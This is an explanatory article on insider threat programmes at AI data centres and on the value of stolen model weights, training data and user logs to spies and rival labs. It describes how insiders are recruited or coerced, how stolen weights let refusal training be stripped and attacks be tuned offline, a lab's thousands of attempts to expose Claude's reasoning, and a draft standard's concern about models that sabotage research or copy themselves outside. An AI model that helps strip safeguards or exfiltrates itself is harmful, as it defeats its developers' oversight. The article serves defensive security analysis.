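# Insider threat programmes at AI data centres and the value of model weights and training data to spies

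## AI data centres, insiders and insider threat programmes

An insider threat programme is a coordinated effort by an organisation's security, personnel and legal staff to prevent, detect and respond to harm by insiders, the people it has authorised to access its sites, systems or information. Since 2011 the US government has required its own agencies to run such programmes to protect classified files. Security researchers now recommend them for companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Those companies train and run their models in AI data centres (also called AI compute facilities), which are buildings full of specialised chips. Rival states and competing firms have good reason to want what these buildings contain.

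### What an AI data centre holds

Training a large AI model means running huge quantities of text, images or code through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions improve. The resulting numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. Training takes a great many GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years. After training, the same kind of data centre runs the model for its users, a stage called inference.

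The storage systems hold several things a spy might want, including the finished weights, which for a frontier model already ran to terabytes when RAND wrote its report. They also hold checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that engineers save during training so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. A late checkpoint is very nearly the finished model. The training data is also stored close to the chips (RAND repeats a rumour of more than ten terabytes for GPT-4), along with the code that runs the training and the cryptographic keys that unlock the rest.

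Security also depends on the hardware and its firmware, the low-level software that a manufacturer builds into a device. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for weights to stay encrypted until they are inside the chip that computes with them. The weights' security then depends partly on the chip, so the draft also calls for protection against physical tampering.

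RAND lists five settings in which a company has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public online service, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. Each setting may need its own copy, and each copy has its own set of people working with or near it. RAND also warns of untracked copies, such as weights a researcher has moved to a separate server to work on. Many of the people near the machines may not be the company's own employees. At RAND's lowest security level, a company keeps its weights mainly with an ordinary cloud provider, so the guards and technicians in the building are the provider's staff or contractors.

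AI researchers usually work away from the data centres. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group on AI security, argued in the talk *Security* that it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert to work beside the machines. At that time, some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops, which Thiergart expected companies to stop.

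The offices mostly hold know-how. An algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, may take only a few sentences to explain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) locates such insights on developers' hard drives, in documentation and collaboration tools, and in the minds of researchers and executives. An engineer can carry one home in memory, unlike a terabyte of weights. A programme confined to the data centre would therefore cover the weights and chips but miss much of the know-how. The draft SL5 standard addresses this by holding remote offices to the same physical rules as data centres if they join the protected network.

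### Who counts as an insider

An insider is anyone an organisation has authorised to access its sites, systems or information, whether or not they are on its payroll. In the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), a manual for US government agencies, "employee" includes contract personnel.

Insiders do harm in different ways, and these differences determine which defences could work. Malicious insiders act from motives of their own, such as a grudge, a cause or money. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, claimed his motive was purely financial, though RAND notes that people who knew him suspected other motives.

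A recruited insider acts because an outsider has persuaded them to, and may have little idea whom they are helping. RAND stresses that recruiters need not reveal their employer or purpose. A recruiter might present the approach as a paid trial of a new product, and can tailor the story to the employee's beliefs, such as that AI progress should slow down.

Coerced insiders act under threats to themselves or their families. The coercion can begin with a small request. RAND describes adversaries who persuade someone to copy a single file by saying it hardly matters, then threaten to expose the copying unless the person keeps cooperating.

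Fraudulently hired insiders intend to misuse their access before they take the job. A state can train candidates and steer them towards sensitive posts, which costs more than bribing an existing employee but gives steadier access. It need not train them for a specific company, because many employers look for much the same things in candidates. Finally, negligent insiders intend no harm but do things like misconfigure a server or plug in a memory stick they found in the car park. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to negligent insiders.

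Checks before hiring may catch a planted candidate but will do little about an employee who becomes a threat after five years of good work. A confidential place to report an approach may help an employee under threat but does nothing about one with a grudge. Limits on how much any one person can copy work against every kind of insider, which is a large part of their appeal. These categories also overlap in practice, since a careless employee who has broken a rule is easier to blackmail.

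A technician who replaces cooling fans and never logs in to anything is still an insider, because access to the site is enough. A programme that relied on login records alone would miss this person. RAND points out that maintenance or cleaning work need not involve the sensitive system, so long as it brings someone into the same room. It cites a press report that a mechanic plugged a USB device into equipment at an Iranian nuclear site as part of Stuxnet, the sabotage operation against Iran's centrifuges. The National Insider Threat Task Force likewise tells agencies to cover people with physical access to classified information as well as users of computer networks.

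A customer with early access to an unreleased model is harder to classify. Read literally, the definition covers every paying user, since each has authorised access to a system, but a category that large is useless for deciding whom to vet. It is more useful to classify customers by what they can reach. A customer who only sends and receives text cannot reach the weights, and RAND treats such users as outsiders, with limits on the number of queries and monitoring for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. A customer with early access also learns confidential facts about what the new model can do. The customer is an insider with respect to those facts, and a contract is the natural control. Where the company installs the model on the customer's own machines, the customer's administrators can reach the weights and need the same scrutiny as the company's own staff.

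An employee who reports wrongdoing to a regulator is an insider, but the American rules for government programmes distinguish lawful whistleblowing from an insider threat. Section 7(e) of *Executive Order 13587* (2011), the presidential order behind those programmes, forbids the bodies it created to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower law protects, according to the text in the Federal Register. The Task Force also wants whistleblower protection officials to take part when an agency designs its programme. Because the clause covers only government employees and contractors making lawful disclosures, a private AI company has to make the same distinction in its own policy, within whatever employment law applies to it. Recruiters can make the distinction less clear to employees. RAND observes that a spy who meets an employee with strong views on openness will tell a story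 about openness. An employee who hands over files because of that story has not reported anything to a regulator, however sincere the motive.

### Where the programmes come from

In 2010 WikiLeaks published large numbers of classified American files that an army analyst had copied. A committee formed after the leak proposed a new structure for guarding classified networks, and the White House presented President Obama's order of 7 October 2011 as the result. The order set up a steering committee, whose early priorities reflected the leak. *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures*, a government paper, lists the five priorities the committee chose in 2012: the risks of removable media, anonymity on networks, insider threat programmes, access control, and auditing across the organisation.

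Under the order, the head of every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks must appoint a senior official to oversee the protection of classified information. The agency head must also run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and report each year on the agency's compliance. The order also created the Insider Threat Task Force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it a year to issue minimum standards that would bind the whole executive branch. The president sent the White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) to agency heads on 21 November 2012, about six weeks late.

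There are twenty-six of these standards, which the Task Force sorts into six groups:

- one or more senior officials who answer for the programme;
- staff to run it;
- training, so that employees know what an insider threat looks like;
- access for the programme to relevant information that other offices hold;
- monitoring of what users do on networks;
- a central function that brings the information together, analyses odd behaviour and decides on a response.

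The last of these is the main purpose, and the Task Force describes the other five as conditions and sources of information that make it possible. Personnel officers may know about a disciplinary dispute, guards about a visit at three in the morning, and network staff about an unusually large download, but each fact may look harmless to the office that has it. The Task Force therefore recommends a working group drawn from security, counterintelligence, information technology, human resources, law enforcement and the inspector general's office, with lawyers and privacy officials alongside. By 2024 the Task Force had assessed more than 97 departments and agencies against the standards.

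In May 2016 the Defense Department amended its industrial security manual so that every cleared contractor must also set up and maintain its own insider threat programme. A cleared contractor is a company that the government has approved to handle classified information. The DCSA, the Defense Department agency that oversees these companies, requires them to have a senior official with a security clearance, self-assessments, training for programme staff, awareness training for everyone else, and monitoring of network activity.

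The weights of a commercial AI model are ordinarily unclassified, so none of this binds an AI company merely because its models are valuable. The Task Force does suggest that agencies can use the same practices for sensitive unclassified material. RAND applied the idea to AI companies. The insider threat programme in its security benchmarks draws its guidance from the Task Force's maturity framework and a guide by CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency.

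### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most discussion of AI security now uses terms from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories, from software flaws and stolen passwords to supply chains, physical entry and human intelligence. It found recorded attacks using nearly all of these vectors, though not necessarily against AI companies. It then defined five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, which describe attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and asked the experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector would be for each attacker. The five security levels are based on these capacities, so a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation. The measures for each level build on those for the levels below.

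| Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical examples | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
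| OC4 | 100, across several professions | A year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states value most | SL5 |

The budget and time in the OC3 row apply to the professional team. An insider has far fewer resources and less expertise, but makes up for this with access. RAND's example of such an insider is a senior member of the research team.

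RAND's security levels don't cover insiders until SL3, although RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A company can therefore meet every SL2 benchmark, with guarded buildings, encrypted weights and good passwords, and still have no plan for a dishonest employee. This gap mattered in May 2025, when Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3.

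SL3 does not cover every insider threat, because the insider in RAND's third category acts with modest means. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited, trained and equipped is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, since RAND counts human intelligence officers among the staff of both. To counter such operations, SL4 calls for an advanced insider threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity, and SL5 calls for everyone's access to the machines to be supervised. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

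RAND's framework rests on expert judgement, and only two of the 32 interviewees were specialists in insider threats. The experts differed widely on how feasible the human intelligence methods were, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. They disagreed more deeply about the upper security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND offers the benchmarks for calibration and says it does not intend them as a standard.

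Other groups have built on RAND's security levels and attacker profiles. The SL5 Task Force took its name from RAND's highest security level and its main adversary from the OC5 profile. Its draft standard also treats AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems as a distinct kind of insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept RAND's five attacker profiles, extended the list of attack vectors to 44, and rated the security of know-how separately, so a company can be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

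## What stolen model weights give a rival

RAND concentrated on weights because they combine the results of everything a developer has paid for. To train a comparable model, a rival would need the chips, the data and the methods. RAND points out that a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure engineers fix before training) and enough chips to run the model. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Saving the expense of training is the best-known reason to steal weights, but a copy has other uses, some of which last longer than the saving.

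### What a thief can do with a copy

Stealing a model's weights saves a rival the large cost of training it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, put a frontier training run at hundreds of millions. These sums exclude experiments, which use most of the computing that AI companies pay for, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A thief benefits from those experiments without running them, but does not learn which ones failed.

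A thief can also strip out the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and they surround the models with filters, monitoring and account bans. Stolen weights come without those surrounding measures, and further training can undo the refusals. Refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Safeguards do hinder people who lack the weights. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that the Chinese company Zhipu had tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Zhipu gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to models that its staff thought were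 less well guarded.

Stolen weights also give a rival privacy, because an intelligence service running its own copy of a model would not expose its activity to the developer. The same report describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used Claude against Ukrainian and European governments. Because the group worked through Anthropic's service, Anthropic could identify more than 20 of the organisations it targeted and one operator's online handle. Anthropic also saw another user, whom it thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, analysing camera footage of a single person in Chengdu. That user believed the requests were going to a Chinese model, but the model's maker was quietly forwarding them to Claude.

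A stolen copy also helps an attacker find weaknesses in systems that the victim still runs. The company can watch an attacker who searches for them through its public service. Anthropic watched one lab send over twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick for exposing the reasoning that Claude works through before it answers. Most of the tricks failed, but some worked. With the weights, an attacker can search offline and without limit, and can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a chosen answer. An input that works on the copy will probably work on the identical model in service, which customers may be using to read their email or write their code. Filters outside the model may still catch the input, and the weakness may disappear when the company moves to a new model.

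If the model is unreleased, a stolen copy also shows how far its developer has got. A government that wants to know whether a foreign model could break into its networks would like to test the model directly. But of all the benefits of stealing weights, this information is the easiest to get by other means. An internal table of test results or an afternoon's conversation with someone who has used the model would supply much of it. AI companies already learn such things about one another by accident. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company caught the Chinese lab MiniMax copying Claude's outputs before MiniMax had released the model it was training on them.

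A rival could also use a stolen model for AI research. Chinese labs already use Claude for this wherever they can get access to it. Anthropic found that Alibaba used Claude to help build practice environments for training its models and to advance its work on model architecture. Zhipu used it to write and score training tasks, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. A stolen model would do the same work, and would do it better if it were more capable than any model on sale.

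### The argument for a prime target

Laid out step by step, the case for treating weights as a prime target of espionage has four premises:

1. The weights contain most of the value of a very expensive project, in a form that someone can copy.
2. The thief can put the copy to use.
3. The thief has no cheaper way to get much the same thing.
4. The value lasts long enough to repay the operation.

Few people would dispute that weights are valuable and can be copied, although moving such a large file out of a guarded building is hard. Weights have leaked before. RAND cited press reports that a model from Meta and another from the French company Mistral had leaked permanently, though it considered it debatable whether both were among the best models of their day. The other premises are weaker, at least for models already on sale.

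### Chips to run the stolen model

The number of chips a thief needs depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. In one of AISI's tests, a model tries to work its way through a simulated company network. A run of 100 million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, averaging about three quarters of a word) cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A thousand such runs would cost about $85,000, a trivial sum for an intelligence agency.

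A rival would need data centres full of chips to sell the stolen model as a service on a large scale, and Chinese companies are short of them. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies, handled 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues, and it accounts for only part of the market. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. American export controls limit the supply of chips to Chinese firms, although smuggled chips and rented cloud machines make up part of the shortfall.

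A shortage of chips therefore limits a commercial thief much more than a spy agency. It would not stop anyone from using a stolen model to plan cyberattacks, sift intercepted messages or look for flaws in the victim's products.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. A rival has no reason to steal a closed model if an open-weight one meets its needs, so the value of a theft depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

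Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI measured gaps of six to ten months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across general capabilities in the first part of 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the lag on cyber skills at six to seven months.

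These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), found a gap of four to six months where the test data was public and eight to ten months where it was private. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

Individual releases can differ from the averages. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. Amodei was talking about cyberattacks, not benchmarks in general, so the release does not quite refute his estimate. Epoch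 AI's October figure for cyber is at the low end of his range.

On these numbers, stealing a newly released model gives a rival a lead of perhaps four to ten months over waiting for a free download. RAND's profile of a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency assumes up to a year of work, so an agency that began planning on the day a model came out could easily finish after an equivalent was free. A one-off theft is therefore hardly worth the effort, but an insider who stays in place is, because they can take whichever model is newest. States also have different reasons to steal. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so Russia can download them, while for China the lag is the distance between its own companies and the leaders.

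All of these comparisons use closed models that testers can access. AISI also warns against projecting the lag into the future. In April 2026 it recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability to date, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

### Distillation through ordinary access

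A rival can also get part of a model's value without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a large number of prompts. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but says Chinese labs have used resellers and fraudulent accounts to distil Claude.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The September report described campaigns by seven labs, and the numbers had grown.

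| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Together these total about 190 million. The other two labs, SenseTime and MiniMax, used the resale trade. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax ran a resale service behind a shell company. Anthropic made these attributions itself and expresses high confidence in them, but it competes with these labs and has long supported export controls against China. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

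The exchanges produced ample text for training. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax's earlier campaign could have yielded 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons step by step. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would total more than a trillion tokens.

It is harder to say how much the labs gained. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation lets a lab match a stronger model with several times less computing, but doesn't make up for having a tenth of the chips. The result also depends heavily on the size of the student model. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion active parameters (the numbers in its weights that it uses for each token) scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The newsletter Interconnects argued that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was so good that distillation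 from American models could have contributed only a relatively small part. Anthropic's numbers are compatible with that argument, because they measure how much Moonshot took, not how much the distillation helped.

Distillation has an advantage over theft because a rival can switch to copying a newer model, while a stolen file stays as it was on the day of the theft. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Like theft, distillation does not carry over the original model's safeguards. In Anthropic's research, a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either.

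Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. A company can also make its outputs less useful for training, for example by showing only a summary of the model's reasoning. And because a distilled model only imitates the original, it is a much poorer guide to the original's exact weaknesses than stolen weights are.

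When a model is on general sale, a rival can use a few thousand false accounts to get some of what the stolen weights would provide, and recruiting an insider is slow and risky by comparison. An insider is worth far more when the company keeps the model to itself.

### How fast a stolen model loses value

Stolen weights will work as well in five years as they do today, but by then there will be better models. Zhang and colleagues used weekly sales on OpenRouter to measure how quickly buyers switch models. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year, mostly to newer models from rival companies. Buyers on OpenRouter can switch very easily, so the figures probably overstate how quickly large companies with settled systems switch.

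The decline also depends on the task. In programming, a frontier model's share of use halved in about nine weeks, while in translation it did not shrink at all. Because the market grew about twelvefold, the typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before. A company that stole a model to compete with the leaders would soon fall behind, but an intelligence agency could still use it to translate intercepted phone calls well.

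Another way to measure the loss is to ask what it would cost the thief to train an equal model from scratch. That cost falls as methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models on a single scale of capability, C, and related it to the amount of computing in the training run, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra computing, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. A developer can therefore reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the computing, because e^(0.297/0.168) is about six.

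Suppose a rival steals a model that costs $300 million to train today. If the computing needed to train an equal model falls sixfold a year and the price of computing stays the same, training one after t years costs $300 million divided by 6^t. That is about $122 million after six months, $50 million after a year and $8 million after two. Measured by the training cost it saves, the value of the theft halves roughly every four and a half months.

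The rate of improvement is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from none to fiftyfold a year, depending mostly on which models they used to fix k.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Cost of an equal model after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $300 million |
| Sixfold | $50 million | $8 million |
| Fiftyfold | $6 million | $0.1 million |

A follower may need even less computing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least computing that any model had used to reach a given level of capability, and found that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, the cost in the example falls to between $5 million and $19 million after one year. Such figures run high if the first model to reach a level used far more computing than it needed, because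 almost any later model then looks like a breakthrough.

The most important assumption is that the thief shares in the gains. Methods do spread through published papers, people who change jobs, and rivals who work out how a new model was built. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several labs had their own within months. But if the leading companies kept their methods secret and the thief learned nothing new, building an equal model two years later would still cost the thief $300 million, all of which the stolen weights would save. Theft is therefore most valuable, and stays valuable longest, to a rival that is bad at research.

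The example counts only the final training run and not the experiments before it, so the true saving starts higher. It also leaves out chip controls, which may raise the value of the theft by making computing more expensive for the thief, and distillation, which lowers it by offering a cheaper way to get an equal model. Finally, it puts no value on what the thief does with the model in the meantime. A few months of hacking with the best model in the world could be worth more to a state than the cost of training it.

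Whether other people can already get the same abilities elsewhere is therefore a better guide than age to when the company can relax a model's protection. A year-old model that still finds software flaws better than any open-weight model deserves guarding, even if it has few customers left.

### A model that speeds up AI research

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft SL5 standard with a lab close to fully automating AI research in mind. At that stage, they argue, a frontier model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the customers it serves. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and Amodei's remark that the current generation of AI may be only one or two years from building the next by itself.

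If they are right, several of the arguments that weights are not worth stealing become weaker. The company would use such a model internally before releasing it, or might never release it, so outsiders could not distil it. Open-weight models would be further behind it than the published lags suggest, because those lags compare released models. Rapid obsolescence would matter less, because the thief would keep whatever the stolen model had helped to discover before it went out of date, including better successors.

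The size of this advantage depends on how much AI speeds up research. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from 2026, estimates that AI made engineering work inside AI companies about 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, and progress also depends on computing and data. At 1.2 times the usual pace, a thief who used the model for six months would make 7.2 months' worth of progress, a gain of about five weeks. The real gain would be smaller, since the thief could have used a released model for some of the same work. If AI tripled the pace of research, the same six months would produce 18 months' worth of progress.

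In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd doubted that a jump in the performance of Anthropic's models meant its researchers were already working three times as fast. Anthropic might have caught up after lagging, or have spent unusually heavily on training. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests a much larger model. In April 2026 Epoch AI called the gains from AI-assisted research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. None of these judgements establishes what the next unreleased model, the one a spy would want, can do.

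Chips matter more for automated research than for espionage, because running the experiments a model proposes takes computing power. A thief with a tenth of the victim's chips can run fewer copies of the model and test fewer of its ideas. Epoch AI expects automated research to widen the gap between companies with a lot of computing power and those with little, even if the ratio of their computing power stays fixed. Theft would slow that widening but would not by itself put the thief ahead.

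A rival that had caught up would still be interested in the other side's data centres. Thiergart argues that sabotage becomes more tempting when two countries are nearly level, because a country delayed by months, weeks or even days when research takes off might never catch up. An attacker with a copy of the weights could practise tampering with it and learn which kinds of tampering the victim would be slow to notice. An insider threat programme designed with this risk in mind would guard unreleased models most closely, starting with their first useful checkpoint.

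## What stolen training data gives a rival

Training data is harder to value than weights because it can include free web pages, answers that took a lawyer an afternoon to write, and users' private conversations with the finished model. A rival developer could train on any of it. Some of it also contains secrets about people and organisations, and anyone who can alter the data can alter how the model behaves.

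### What each kind of data costs

Most training data by volume is raw web text copied from public pages. It is not scarce, and a thief would learn little from it except which sites the developer had copied. That list might interest someone who wanted to sue over copyright.

Developers then filter the text, remove duplicates and decide how much code, mathematics or fiction to include. They can choose a mixture by training small models on several candidates and comparing the results, which mainly takes computing power and researchers' time. No other company has made quite the same choices, and a rival with the filtered text could skip many of those experiments. A written list of the sources, proportions and filtering rules might fill only a few pages.

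A rival could also steal training data written by experts. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article about the people who do this work, describes a project at Mercor, an American company that recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers. Several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. One worker came to Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. At $45 an hour, a four-hour task costs $180 in wages. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), so the customer would pay roughly $270. A rival that stole the data would get finished examples to train on and would see what the developer considers good work in each profession.

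Human ratings usually cost less than human-written answers, since scoring an answer takes less time than writing one. A rival could learn from them what kind of answers the developer prefers, such as how long or blunt they should be. But chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding clever while remaining unreliable, and developers started paying for reinforcement learning tasks, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A computer can check whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write the grading criteria.

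A rival that stole a developer's tasks and graders would learn which skills the developer was working on and could use them to teach its own models those skills. Industry insiders quoted prices for related data in 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on data suppliers. A record of what one user did in an application sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a workplace task sells for around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500).

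Synthetic data is text that a model has written, and it takes computing time to produce. If the model is on sale, a rival can get similar text through distillation. If the model is unreleased, the developer's own store of its outputs may be the only source, and a thief could use that store to distil the model. The store need not be large. The four billion tokens that would be enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 come to about 16 gigabytes at four characters a token, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

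User logs, the records of people's conversations with a model, would show a rival what people want from the model and where it fails to provide it. A company collects these logs at almost no extra cost while running its service, but a rival without those users cannot produce them itself.

### Data a rival can get without stealing

By volume, most training data is public, and a state that wants web text can collect it with far less trouble than running a spy. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, warns of state-backed thieves who want training data so that their countries can have their own AI. Raw web text would be of little value to such thieves, but the expert tasks, the unreleased synthetic data and the logs are not public.

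A rival can buy a lot of expert data legally. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and is looking for more customers there, including Chinese model developers, Osawa reported in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The founders of two competing suppliers, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

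Stolen training data is worth less when a rival can buy data legally, but it still has value. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers. That share alone is more than the six Chinese labs reportedly spend with all American suppliers in a year. Some buyers also reportedly pay for exclusive rights to their data. And a rival that orders its own tasks doesn't learn what the leading labs have ordered, which may be more useful than the data itself.

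### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code stole login credentials from companies that used the library. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

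*AI's Dirty Secret Exposed*, a weaker source from Captain Compliance, lists the stolen data as about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database. If that is right, more than three quarters of the data was about people.

It remains unclear how much training data the thieves got. Unconfirmed reports said they might have customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects, and Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the gang's claims. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta had still not resumed in July, but the other labs evidently kept buying. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor's half-year revenue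 was by then 70% higher than a year earlier and that the company was negotiating a valuation of $20 billion.

The contractors' records would be useful to a spy even if no customer's dataset leaked. A recruiter could use them to find people who work on AI projects and see their faces, professions and proof of identity. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions and lists biometric data and computer screenshots among the exposed material. Mercor had required at least some contractors to install monitoring software on their computers. A screenshot of someone writing a confidential task also records the task, so monitoring insiders can create another store of secrets to protect.

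### User logs as intelligence

Conversation logs reveal much more about a particular person than a model's weights do, because the weights retain only fragments of the training data. People paste contracts, source code, medical questions and passwords into chatbots. An intelligence service with the logs could look for officials with debts or a sick child and use that to decide whom to approach. Logs can also contain evidence about spies, so the sponsors of the Russian-speaking group that Anthropic caught using Claude would presumably like to see what Anthropic recorded.

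An experiment in 2026 showed how easily prompts leak. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, sent AI services two million prompts containing decoys. Each prompt had a unique web link and fake keys to an Amazon cloud account. If anyone used a key, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read.

The decoys exposed break-ins at three companies that run models for others, none of which had noticed, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest break-in, the thief got every test request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and tried some of the keys within hours. Dragos thinks the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too. Some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" setting,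 under which the provider promises not to store them routinely. This does not stop an intruder or a dishonest administrator from copying requests as they arrive.

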